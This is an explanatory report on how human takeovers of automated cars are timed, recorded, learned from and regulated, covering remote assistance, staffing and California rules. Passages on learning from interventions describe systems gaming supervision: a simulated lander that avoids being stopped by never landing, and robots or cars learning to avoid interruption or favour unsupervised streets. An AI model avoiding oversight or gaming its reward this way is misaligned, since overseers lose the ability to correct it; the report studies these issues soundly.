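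Reporting hard braking creates a different incentive. Only braking in automated mode counts, so a driver can keep an event out of the report by taking over and braking by hand, which if anything rewards early takeovers. The greater danger is that a developer might make the software brake more gently to stay below the reporting threshold. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 25 metres to stop at 4.9 m/s², compared with 17.5 metres at 7 m/s², and a pedestrian could easily be within those extra 7.5 metres. The California DMV raised the threshold partly because hard braking is often the right response, but anyone who ranks companies by these events will overlook that.

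Immobilisations happen in cars without a test driver, so nobody at the wheel can hold back from taking over. A company can still keep its count down if a remote assistant gets the car moving again, even after a long wait in traffic, because an immobilisation counts only when someone has to retrieve or drive the car.

Crashes are the hardest events to hide or reclassify, and a driver who holds back from taking over makes them more likely. But crashes are too rare to reveal much about a small fleet. Notices of noncompliance depend on an officer seeing the violation. If a driver let the car run a red light on an empty street, as in Koopman's example, none of the new reports would include it.

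## How does the timing of a takeover change the data and what the system learns?

A precautionary takeover may no longer appear in California's reports, but the developer still has a recording of it and can use it to train the next version of the software. What the software learns depends partly on when the driver acted. If the driver brakes early, the recording doesn't show whether the car would have stopped by itself. Late braking makes the car's mistake clear in the recording, but the only correction the software can copy is an emergency stop.

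### What a takeover records

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai that record the 30 seconds before and after every takeover. Each recording contains the sensor data, the system's plans and what the driver did after taking over.

Ten times a second, this system generates 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and follows the one it scores highest. Even an early takeover therefore leaves a record of the car's planned path, but not of what the car would have done, because the system would have revised its plan about 60 times in those six seconds.

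The fleet's records also classify takeovers by problem. About 36% concerned navigation (such as failing to make a right turn), 34% concerned lane changes and 22% concerned avoiding obstacles. The driver's reason is harder to record because no sensor measures it. Uber has tried to collect it with tablet buttons, and Tesla has asked owners to select a reason.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of how robots learn, recommends storing the action the machine proposed separately from the action it carried out, along with the trigger and the outcome. Otherwise, a trip that the car finished only with help can be mistaken for a success.

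### Copying the correction

The simplest way to learn from a takeover is to imitate what the driver did. Imitation has a well-known weakness when the examples contain only good driving. A car that drifts half a metre off course is then in a position the data doesn't cover, so its next move may be worse, and the errors build up.

An algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") deals with this by collecting an expert's corrections in the situations the learner's own driving leads to. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that this is awkward with a human expert, because a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the car follows the expert or the learner. The person steering experiences this as a delay in the controls, and people tend to overcorrect.

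Kelly and colleagues' version, human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide who drives:

1. Train a first version of the system on ordinary human driving.
2. Let it drive while a person watches.
3. When the person judges that the car is no longer safe, the person takes over and steers it back to safety.
4. Record the person's driving from the takeover until the system gets control back.
5. Add these recordings to the earlier data and retrain the system.
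6. Repeat from step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. The car was real but the parked cars were simulated, so hitting one harmed nobody. The system trained this way had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger version had one collision and left the road once, and the version trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. They warn that the test was too small to support strong statistical conclusions.

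The timing of a takeover affects the data because the algorithm learns nothing from the seconds before the driver takes over. If drivers wait until they have to brake hard, the algorithm gets examples of hard braking but none of slowing down in good time.

Second, the algorithm uses takeovers to estimate which situations the system can't handle safely. It trains several neural networks and measures how much they disagree at the moment of each takeover. It then averages the disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers and uses that average as the limit for a safe situation. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in situations above this limit. Drivers who waited longer to take over would probably do so when the networks disagreed more, which would raise the limit. Kelly and colleagues found that even a fairly small increase in the limit made the method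 classify dangerous places as safe.

They also say that the method doesn't suit tasks in which the person can't quickly recognise danger and react. This seriously limits its use in a car that fails once in 10,000 miles without alerting the supervisor.

### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLIF* that when a driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, for example, the system should learn to avoid the situation rather than copy the braking. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0.

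The learner also applies some of the penalty to the steps that led to the takeover. Suppose the car acts ten times a second and the penalty shrinks by 1% with each step back. A move three seconds before an unavoidable takeover then counts as 0.99³⁰ × −1, or about −0.74. The system can therefore learn to slow down three seconds earlier, even though no driver demonstrated this.

Luo and colleagues report that the method performed two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, with a wider gap when the human corrections were poor. The tasks, such as walking and inserting parts, did not include driving. The method also relies on people intervening more often when the machine is doing worse. Drivers weaken that link when they take over because someone behind is honking, or when they let the car run a red light on an empty street.

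A system that only tries to avoid takeovers may do so without completing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The lander learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it didn't land. A car could similarly learn to wait indefinitely at a junction.

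How much the system learns from a takeover depends on the supervisor's rule for intervening. Only the best behaviour avoids interventions if the supervisor steps in at every departure from the best action, whereas many behaviours, including bad ones, avoid them if the supervisor steps in for just one kind of mistake. An instruction to act only to prevent a crash is close to the second extreme, because the system can stray from its lane without triggering a takeover unless it nearly hits something.

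Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to have the system minimise

takeovers + ω × (change from its previous driving)

where ω sets how strongly the system sticks to its old habits. This removes the reason to hover or wait forever, provided the old driving was reasonably good. It wouldn't fix a bad habit that never led to a takeover.

Some methods also learn from the times when nobody takes over. *MILE* (2025) models how people decide to intervene, so leaving the machine alone counts as evidence about how satisfied they are with it. This is sensible if they are free to intervene, but if an employer has told them to wait, the method could count their obedience as satisfaction.

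The penalty also has to start at the right moment. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an approach that counts the drive as "bad" from shortly before the takeover, to allow for the driver's delay. But a single allowance can't fit every driver. Someone who brakes on first seeing a problem may do so half a second after it appears, while someone told to wait may have seen it three seconds before taking over.

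### Learning what the driver preferred

A takeover also lets the system compare what it was going to do with what the driver did. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) first trains a system to copy the expert's corrections, then trains it to favour the expert's action over its own. The system scored 12.5% higher than the previous best method on a simulated driving test. The expert was a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated road, so inattention and fear of a reprimand did not affect its takeovers.

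The comparison applies from the moment of the takeover, which may be too late. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore also use the second before it. Their simulated expert takes over when, for example, a collision is a second away. Nobody has demonstrated how to drive during the preceding second, so they label it with a written warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Their model connects words with driving actions, so it learns from these warnings to act sooner.

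The average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, was 7.23 seconds before this training. Training on takeover data with improved labels raised it to 7.53 seconds, and including the extra second raised it to 7.99. After three rounds of the full method, the system successfully completed 73.7% of the test routes, up from 64.8%.

Results were best when takeovers made up 20% of the training samples and worst when they made up all of them, presumably because a system also needs to learn from ordinary driving.

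The best evidence from real takeovers comes from Ren and colleagues, who used 11,162 of them. They create alternatives to the recorded driving by moving each driver's correction up to 2.5 seconds earlier and, in case the takeover was unneeded, by varying the system's own plans. A separate model scores these alternatives, and the system learns from one only if it scores clearly better than the recorded driving. This happened about a third of the time in the six seconds before takeovers.

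They tested the results in 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The table shows how often the car got through a scene without a collision or another failure.

| Training | All scenes | Another car cuts in | Unprotected left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None from takeovers | 70.9% | 86.9% | 42.6% |
| Copying the recorded driving | 75.3% | 84.9% | 63.8% |
| Ren and colleagues' method | 81.6% | 92.7% | 72.3% |

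Copying helped overall, but made the car slightly worse at dealing with vehicles that cut in. Timing seems to have mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, the success rate was about 75% when the corrections were shifted by only half a second, 76% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that the most useful correction often began about two seconds before the driver acted. But the longer shifts also gave the scoring model more options, so earlier timing may not explain the whole gain.

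### Should the driver wait so that engineers can see the failure?

Test drivers on Tesla's Project Rodeo said they were told to wait until a crash was close before taking over. According to Electrek's summary, the engineers want this because they have more data to work with the longer the car drives itself.

Suppose a car passes its usual braking point for a stop sign. If the driver takes over immediately, the data won't show whether the car would have braked harder a moment later, though waiting one more second might have made that clear. The system's recorded plan helps, but a plan to stop doesn't prove that the car would have stopped.

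An experiment with logic games suggests that learners can benefit from a short delay before correction. In *PIVOT* (2026), a teacher corrected a student model either at the start or after the student had made an attempt. On Minesweeper, the average score was 14.8 with correction at the start, 19.3 after a short attempt and 12.5 after the longest one. Results for the longer attempts varied between games. A bad move in Minesweeper hurts nobody, so the benefit of a short wait there is weak evidence about whether a driver should delay.

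On the road, waiting to take over can greatly increase the expected loss. In an earlier invented example, waiting a second cut the share of crashes that a takeover prevents from 0.8 to 0.5. If the driver can already see that the car is failing, the chance of a crash without a takeover might be one in two. With a loss of 1,000,000 per crash, the extra second then adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 1,000,000, or 150,000, to the expected loss. To justify the delay, seeing the real failure would have to be worth at least that much more than simulating it. The cyclist bears much of the risk of collecting this data for the company.

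Philip Koopman, the critic of disengagement rates, and Alex Roy, formerly of the self-driving developer Argo AI, replied that such failures should happen on closed courses or in simulation. Their point is that a company can get the data, however valuable, without using the public as test subjects.

Staged tests on closed courses, however, are hard to repeat exactly and involve few kinds of vehicles and obstacles, according to Waabi, a developer that promotes its own mix of real driving and simulation. Using real objects also rules out some of the most dangerous scenarios. Simulated parked cars, like those Kelly and colleagues used, are one way around that last problem, because the driver can safely wait as long as the engineers like before avoiding them.

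Waymo (2020) uses its closed course alongside public roads. It gathers data on the road, searches it for interesting encounters, and then tests software changes.

The learning methods further weaken the case for waiting to take over. A late takeover gives a better record of the failure but a worse record of how to avoid it, and Ren and colleagues got the best results by moving drivers' corrections earlier. Even a company that cared only about its software would have some reason to want early takeovers.

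### Replaying a takeover in simulation

Counterfactual simulation is the main alternative to waiting. The details vary, but it generally works like this:

1. Engineers rebuild the scene from the recording, including the road and everyone near the car.
2. They put a simulated car where the real one was at the takeover, at the same speed and in the same direction.
3. The software drives it. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the simulator also generates what the cameras and laser scanner would have picked up from each new position.
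4. The simulator moves the other road users, either along their recorded paths or according to a model of how they would react.
5. It checks whether the car hits anything or breaks another rule that the engineers have set.
6. The engineers classify the takeover as needed or unneeded.

The fourth step causes the most trouble. Ren and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both replay the recorded paths of other road users, who may have been reacting to the takeover. For example, if a driver takes over and brakes, a motorist in the next lane might move into the gap. In the replay, the car doesn't brake but the motorist still moves over, and the two collide. This makes the takeover look necessary, although the motorist would have stayed in their lane if the driver hadn't braked.

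The simulation can also make a necessary takeover look unnecessary. If the real pedestrian jumped back at the sound of hard braking, the simulated pedestrian jumps back too, even though the simulated car never braked, so the car misses.

Modelling people's reactions, as Waymo did for Phoenix, avoids these errors, but small mistakes in the model grow quickly. If a motorist would have braked 2 m/s² harder than the model predicts, the motorist's simulated position is wrong by 1 metre after one second and by 9 metres, or about two car lengths, after three.

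The best technical argument for late takeovers is that they leave less to simulate. If a driver acts three seconds before a possible collision, the simulator has to predict three seconds of other people's behaviour, compared with only half a second if the driver acts with half a second left.

A replay can also miss a failure because its simulated sensor data is inexact or because it ends too soon. A system that failed because of glare may work perfectly on a simulated image with slightly different glare. Gao and colleagues' training scenes last only two seconds, which is long enough to practise an emergency but too short to show a car avoiding a cyclist and then blocking a junction. Engineers also decide what counts as trouble, for instance whether to count a car missing a pedestrian by an inch, as in Koopman's example.

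Replaying the scene many times, with slightly different speeds and reactions, is better than replaying it once. But even 100 replays without a crash only rule out, with 95% confidence, a crash risk above about 3%. The hypothetical driver who counted the whole loss from a crash would take over at a far lower risk, 1 in 6,700. A set of replays without a crash is therefore a poor reason to criticise the driver for taking over, though it is a good reason not to penalise the software heavily.

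### When a takeover teaches the wrong lesson

Some takeovers aren't caused by a mistake by the system, and learning from them can make the system worse. Suppose a trip on route A earns 10 points if it is uninterrupted, but a supervisor interrupts half of these trips, which then earn 0. Route B always earns 6. A system that averages its experience values A at 5 and chooses B, even though A is better when nobody interrupts.

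*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives an example with the same arithmetic. A warehouse robot earns 1 for fetching a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going out is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. A car could similarly learn to avoid the street outside a school if company policy required test drivers to take over there.

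Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, already have this property. If route A has two steps, entering it and finishing it, the Sarsa algorithm values entering by what actually happened next, which averages 5 points because of the interruptions. Q-learning values entering by the best action available next, which is finishing the route for 10 points, so it chooses A.

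*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this result to other ways of overriding a system. It shows that one version of Sarsa ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. Methods that only compare total rewards adapt to overrides instead, and can have an incentive to avoid supervision. A car trained this way might favour streets where drivers tend not to take over. But a system that ignores overrides won't learn to avoid damaging itself in ways that limit what it can do.

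Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted trips can also bias learning. Suppose route A yields 10 in dry weather and 2 in the wet, and supervisors interrupt only the wet trips. After deletion, A appears to be worth 10. If half of all days are wet, its true average is 6, so a route that always yields 7 would be better. Driving data could easily have this problem, because people take over most readily when conditions are difficult. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves that deletion can work for several systems learning together, but only under certain assumptions, including that each system gets a signal when an interruption occurs.

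Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee is hard to use on the road for two reasons. It assumes that the designers have already defined the right reward, whereas developers often use takeovers to find out what good driving is. The learner also has to see what happens without an interruption, so supervisors can't interrupt every time a given situation comes up during learning. They can sometimes leave a robot out in the rain, but a test driver can't let the car continue towards a cyclist, even occasionally. Simulation can supply the missing outcomes instead.

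What the system should learn therefore depends on why the driver acted:

| Reason for the takeover | What the system should learn |
|---|---|
| The car was about to run a stop sign | Its plan was wrong, probably for some time before the takeover |
| The driver wasn't sure the car had noticed a cyclist | Nothing until someone checks the plan, though braking earlier might reassure people |
| Another motorist ran a red light | How to respond to the danger, but not that its route was a mistake |
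| A sensor failed | How to stop safely, while engineers fix the sensor |
| The route ended | Nothing |

### How Vay's analysts chose which takeovers to count

Takeover data can need a lot of sorting before anyone can draw conclusions from it. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed 183 relevant disengagements involving trainee remote drivers at Vay, over about 14,292 km in Las Vegas, or one every 78 km. Vay's safety drivers override a human instead of an automated system, but the analysts also had to separate mistakes from everything else.

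That figure covers only some takeovers. According to *Learning from Disengagements*, a shorter account of the same data, the analysts left out very short sessions, special system tests, and drives in private test areas or outside the approved conditions. They also excluded takeovers that followed a technical failure or another road user's mistake, and kept only those in which the safety driver had been right to act. They then used video to classify the remote driver's errors, such as braking late for a sign.

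These filters suit a study of how people learn to drive remotely, but not a study of whether the service is safe, because a lost connection can injure someone no matter how skilled the remote driver is.

Interventions became much less frequent over each trainee's first 400 km, and Hans and Adamy interpret this as learning. That is plausible, but all 25 trainees contributed to the first 200 km and only 16 drove beyond 500 km. If weaker trainees were more likely to drop out, the average would have improved even without any learning. The safety drivers may also have let more small mistakes pass as they gained experience alongside the trainees. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced people, who waited until closer to the point where the robot failed.

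Most of the mistakes at Vay were minor. In 104 of the 183 cases, the worst likely result was a small traffic violation or another road user having to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage. If the safety drivers had acted only to prevent crashes, most of these mistakes would probably not have been recorded as takeovers.

Like Aurora's pilots, the safety drivers had some warning of mistakes. Remote drivers announced what they were about to do, and the safety driver could take over if the remote driver did something else. If an automated car displayed its next move, its test driver could take over before the car acted on a bad plan, and the recording would still show the mistake.

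## What changes when the supervisor has no steering wheel?

Nearly all the supervisors described so far could brake and steer the car. A monitor in the passenger seat can do little more than stop it, and a remote assistant may be hundreds of miles away, dealing with one car after another.

### The monitor in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. The employee could stop the car but couldn't readily drive it, because the wheel and pedals were on the driver's side.

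Stopping prevents many crashes, but not those where the car has to move out of another vehicle's way. In the threshold rule, s is the chance that a takeover prevents the crash. Suppose having only a stop control halves s, from 0.8 to 0.4. For a monitor who counts the whole loss from a crash, the threshold then doubles from 0.00015 to 0.0003. The other drawbacks of acting, k, are probably larger too, because the monitor can't simply drive on after stopping in a traffic lane with a customer aboard. If k rises from 20 to 100, the threshold reaches 0.0005, more than three times that of a test driver in the same car.

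A careful monitor with only a stop control should therefore let the car continue in some situations where a careful test driver would take over, so the public gets less protection. But the monitor can't make a steering mistake like the one in Mountain View, where Waymo's test driver steered into a motorcyclist's path.

Moving the employee to the passenger seat lets customers see an empty driver's seat, which probably matters to a company selling the idea of a driverless car. It doesn't save a salary, since there is still one employee per car. Tesla also tried rides with no monitor, but Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, reported that the company had quietly paused them.

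### What a remote assistant can do, and how quickly

A remote assistant usually acts only when the car requests help. At Waymo, the process works like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, and sends a request.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant with the right training.
3. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
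5. The assistant returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The car stays in charge of the driving throughout, and Waymo says it usually resolves the problem before anyone answers.

This description comes from one of seven letters that developers sent to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, after Markey asked how they use remote staff. Interiano (2026) wrote for the truck developer, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, that a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request went unanswered. The table summarises four of the other letters.

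| Company | What remote staff can do | How the company judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Correctness and handling time |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Requests completed, and time taken to connect and resolve them |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Records of past requests and direct observation |
| Tesla | Change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Audits of whether they took the right action |

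Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

Remote assistance is too slow to prevent an imminent collision. The median one-way data delay between a Waymo car and an assistant is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The assistant takes much longer to read the request and respond, and Waymo puts the average total at "a matter of seconds". At 30 mph, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds and 132 feet in three seconds, so Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

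The software therefore determines when a person gets involved, instead of the supervisor. A test driver can miss a needed takeover by looking away, but an assistant who isn't watching the car can't notice a hazard at all, so nobody will step in if the software doesn't detect that it needs help.

Cruise's crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows how little time remote assistants may have to respond, even after the car has detected a problem. Another motorist hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024), a three-second video reached the assistants in Arizona only after the car had misclassified the crash as a side collision and begun to pull over without waiting for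 their answer. An internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the assistants saw.

Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision, with or without confirmation from a person. That is usually sensible, but it would be dangerous in a case like Cruise's unless the car could tell that someone was underneath it.

### How many cars can one assistant help?

A test driver earns the same wages whether they take over once in a shift or 50 times. But when a remote assistant is shared among many cars, each request they handle makes other cars wait.

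Cruise disclosed enough in 2023 to estimate how long each remote assistance session lasted. According to CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), assistants were in session for 2–4% of the time a car was on the road, and there was roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Cruise didn't give the cars' average speed. At an assumed 12 mph, a car that sends a request every 4.5 miles sends one every 22.5 minutes. If sessions take up 3% of that time, each lasts about 40 seconds.

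A fleet of 100 such cars produces 180 minutes of sessions an hour, enough to keep three assistants constantly busy. But requests come in bursts, so three assistants would fall further and further behind. The next table uses a standard call-centre formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length.

| Assistants for 100 cars | Cars per assistant | Time spent in sessions | Average wait | Answered within 3 seconds |
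|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 75% | 20 seconds | 53% |
| 5 | 20 | 60% | 5 seconds | 80% |
| 6 | 17 | 50% | 1 second | 92% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 38% | 0.1 seconds | 99% |

Cruise reported that its staff answered more than 98% of requests within three seconds, which is better than the table's figure for 15 to 20 cars per assistant. A larger pool of assistants would explain most of the difference, because a burst of requests is less likely to occupy all of them at once. With 300 cars and 15 assistants, the formula gives about 97%.

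The table also shows why a company would want quick answers. If the four assistants in the first row took 20 seconds per request instead of 40, the average wait would fall from 20 seconds to less than one. Halving the number of requests instead would cut the wait to about one second. A manager who is short of staff can therefore shorten waits without hiring, either by hurrying the assistants or by making the cars less ready to request help.

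Some ways of reducing requests are plainly good. Motional told Markey that getting cars past unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding things. But a company could also reduce requests by raising the level of doubt at which the car sends one, and the staffing figures would look the same in both cases.

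Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, argued that there was little to gain from cutting requests further. He was defending Cruise against claims that it relied too much on people, but he had a good point about cost. Suppose an assistant costs $30 an hour. Going from one assistant per car to one per 20 cars cuts the cost per car-hour from $30 to $1.50. Going from 20 cars to 40 saves only another 75 cents.

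The incentive is much stronger when many cars need help at once, because a company can't quickly hire and train more people. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Zoox has a better policy for such days, at least in theory. It tracks how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service when too few are available to support them.

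Assistants have their own reasons to be quick. Waymo and Motional both measure how long they take. Accuracy matters too, because Waymo immediately withdraws an assistant's certification after a mistake, until they complete more training. But a company can time every request automatically, whereas someone has to review an answer to know whether it was right, and Waymo's team leaders coach assistants using a sample of events. An assistant who spends an extra ten seconds checking a doubtful scene will have a slower time, even though a careless answer might never have been reviewed.

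The work should be less monotonous than watching a reliable car, but an assistant first sees the street when the request arrives and may have only a few seconds to understand it.

### What Waymo and Tesla disclosed in 2026

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. That is more than twice as many vehicles per assistant as Cruise had, but the two ratios aren't directly comparable, because Cruise counted cars on the road and Waymo counted its whole fleet, including cars that were parked or charging.

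Miles driven per hour of assistant duty are a fairer comparison. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty. Cruise's figure was 180 to 240 miles, at the assumed speed of 12 mph. Waymo's higher figure could mean that its cars send fewer requests per mile, that its assistants are busier, or that they answer faster. Only fewer requests per mile would clearly be a good sign for safety.

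None of the seven companies would reveal how often remote assistants step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo treats the rate at which its vehicles request help as a trade secret. It told Markey that the rate per mile had fallen over time and that the raw number wasn't material to understanding how well its system performs. Tesla disclosed neither a request rate nor a staffing ratio.

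The companies have some reason to keep their request rates secret. If the rates were public, journalists would probably rank developers by them, as they did with disengagement rates, and caution would again look like poor performance. But secrecy also prevents a regulator from noticing that a company's requests have halved and asking why.

Tesla's testimony was misleading in one respect. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, its vice president of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said that the driving controls "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle", as Tangermann reported. In its letter to Markey the following month, Tesla acknowledged that remote staff can drive a car directly, but only after other options have failed and the car has slowed to 2 mph or less. Tesla could reply that its software has to grant access first, but a senator who heard only the testimony would not have expected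 remote driving at 10 mph.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake by a remote assistant happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

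The car had operated correctly until a person intervened, much as in Mountain View. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, and the bus stayed put while several vehicles went by. A hurried glance or a poor view of the bus seems more plausible, but the NTSB hasn't yet determined the cause, and it doesn't mention time pressure in its preliminary findings.

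We can't tell from one case how often assistants are wrong. The Austin school district had reported several other Waymo cars passing stopped buses that school year, and a month before this incident Waymo had told regulators it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. This case became public partly because the bus had cameras. A wrong answer about a blocked lane on an empty street would probably go unnoticed outside the company.

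### Does it help that the car makes the final decision?

All seven companies argue that their cars remain responsible for driving safely and will ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the Senate hearing that an assistant's guidance was "just one additional input".

This is a good answer for hazards the car can detect by itself. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can wait. Waymo has published a video of a car doing this, and says it tests the ability with every software release. Because the car can react by itself, a quarter-second delay also matters far less than it would if the assistant were steering.

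The reply is much weaker when the car has requested help because it can't interpret what it has detected. Suppose a car calculates a 60% chance that a bus's signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

It is now reasonable for the car to rely on the assistant's answer, even in the rare case when it is wrong. If the car ignored such answers, requesting them would be pointless. It could still wait because a 1.5% risk is too high near children, or consult a second assistant, but both take time that the company is trying to save.

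The companies are right that remote assistants aren't secretly driving the cars. But an assistant can still cause a car to do something dangerous, and the car's final check won't catch every mistake. The companies' argument may help in assigning blame, because if the car is the driver, its developer will find it harder to blame an assistant the way prosecutors blamed Rafaela Vasquez for the Tempe crash.

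### What California requires of remote staff

Under California's 2026 rules, a company must tell the DMV who its remote assistants are, and train and certify them for their tasks. They must be able to immobilise a car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. The DMV based its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers on SAE's after developers objected to its draft. Tesla's last-resort control would probably count as remote driving.

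Remote drivers and assistants both need a valid driver's licence, and the department accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years and have no negligent-driving points. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but the California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and the truck limit wouldn't apply to them because they only give advice.

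Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to staff an emergency line where someone who knows the car's situation answers within 30 seconds. Given the 53-minute hold in San Francisco, this is probably the most useful of the new requirements, and it forces companies to keep some staff in reserve. But it covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars.

The Assembly's overview of the rules lists no maximum number of cars per assistant, and no duty to report how often cars request help or assistants answer wrongly. The new reports on immobilised cars may reveal a staff shortage if it leaves cars stranded, but they wouldn't include the Austin incident, because that car kept moving.

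Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he has asked federal regulators to investigate and is preparing a bill on where assistants work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. Reporting looks the most valuable of these, because an assistant in Michigan with a fast connection could still give the wrong answer about a school bus.

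## Which rules, incentives and measurements would lead to well-timed takeovers?

Companies that test automated cars with a person at the wheel can influence takeovers through their rules, the behaviour they pay for, how they arrange shifts and which takeovers they question. Few published studies compare these options on working test drivers. Most of the evidence comes from accidents, experiments on other drivers, or aviation, and some proposals are supported only by argument.

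| Decision | Most promising option | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover rule | Require a takeover when the car misses a checkpoint, and allow one at any time | Borrowed from airlines, where pilots mostly ignore a similar rule |
| Rebukes | Never penalise the decision to take over | Borrowed from aviation, and argued from test drivers' accounts |
| Pay and promotion | Leave takeover counts out of both | Argued |
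| Working hours | Short stints with frequent breaks | Borrowed from vigilance experiments and other transport jobs |
| Crew | Two people, including late in testing | Argued from the Tempe crash |
| Attention monitoring | Live alerts, followed by coaching | Alerts tested on private drivers, coaching argued |
| Practice | Staged failures on closed courses | Practice with takeovers tested in a driving simulator, without random assignment |
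| Review | A safety team outside the development team | Argued |

The most detailed guidance comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE International, and covers how to select, train and oversee test drivers (AVSC, 2019). SAE International (2020) incorporated that guidance into J3018, its document on road testing, and upgraded J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice.

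Britain's national standards body, BSI, published a guide called *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021), also known as PAS 1884. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* covers trials in public places. The code creates no new legal duties, but the department warns that a company's failure to follow it may be relevant to liability.

### What should the takeover rule be?

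A rule can require drivers to take over when they feel uncomfortable, when the car isn't doing what it should, or only when a crash is imminent. Developers have used versions of all three.

The guidance favours taking over early. AVSC wants training that helps drivers "take control prior to a potentially unsafe condition". Under the 2023 edition of the British code, drivers are expected to anticipate the need to intervene, and to watch the road even if the system doesn't request a takeover. PAS 1884 recommends training on "abort criteria" and on the points where control passes between driver and system. Under BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), a company's safety case, the document in which it argues that its trial is safe, must provide assurance that drivers can override the system in "proactive takeovers" as well as emergencies.

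If a company told its drivers to wait for imminent danger, that would be hard to reconcile with any of this advice. But neither AVSC nor the 2023 code turns the principle into an instruction that a driver could apply at a stop sign. The Department for Transport updated the code in June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to the list of revisions on its web page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019).

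The simplest rule is for drivers to take over when they feel uncomfortable, and it covers hazards that nobody thought to list. But drivers feel less discomfort as they come to trust the car, so this rule might not have helped those who crashed on Volvo's test track. The rule also lets a manager tell a driver afterwards that they had no reason to be uncomfortable.

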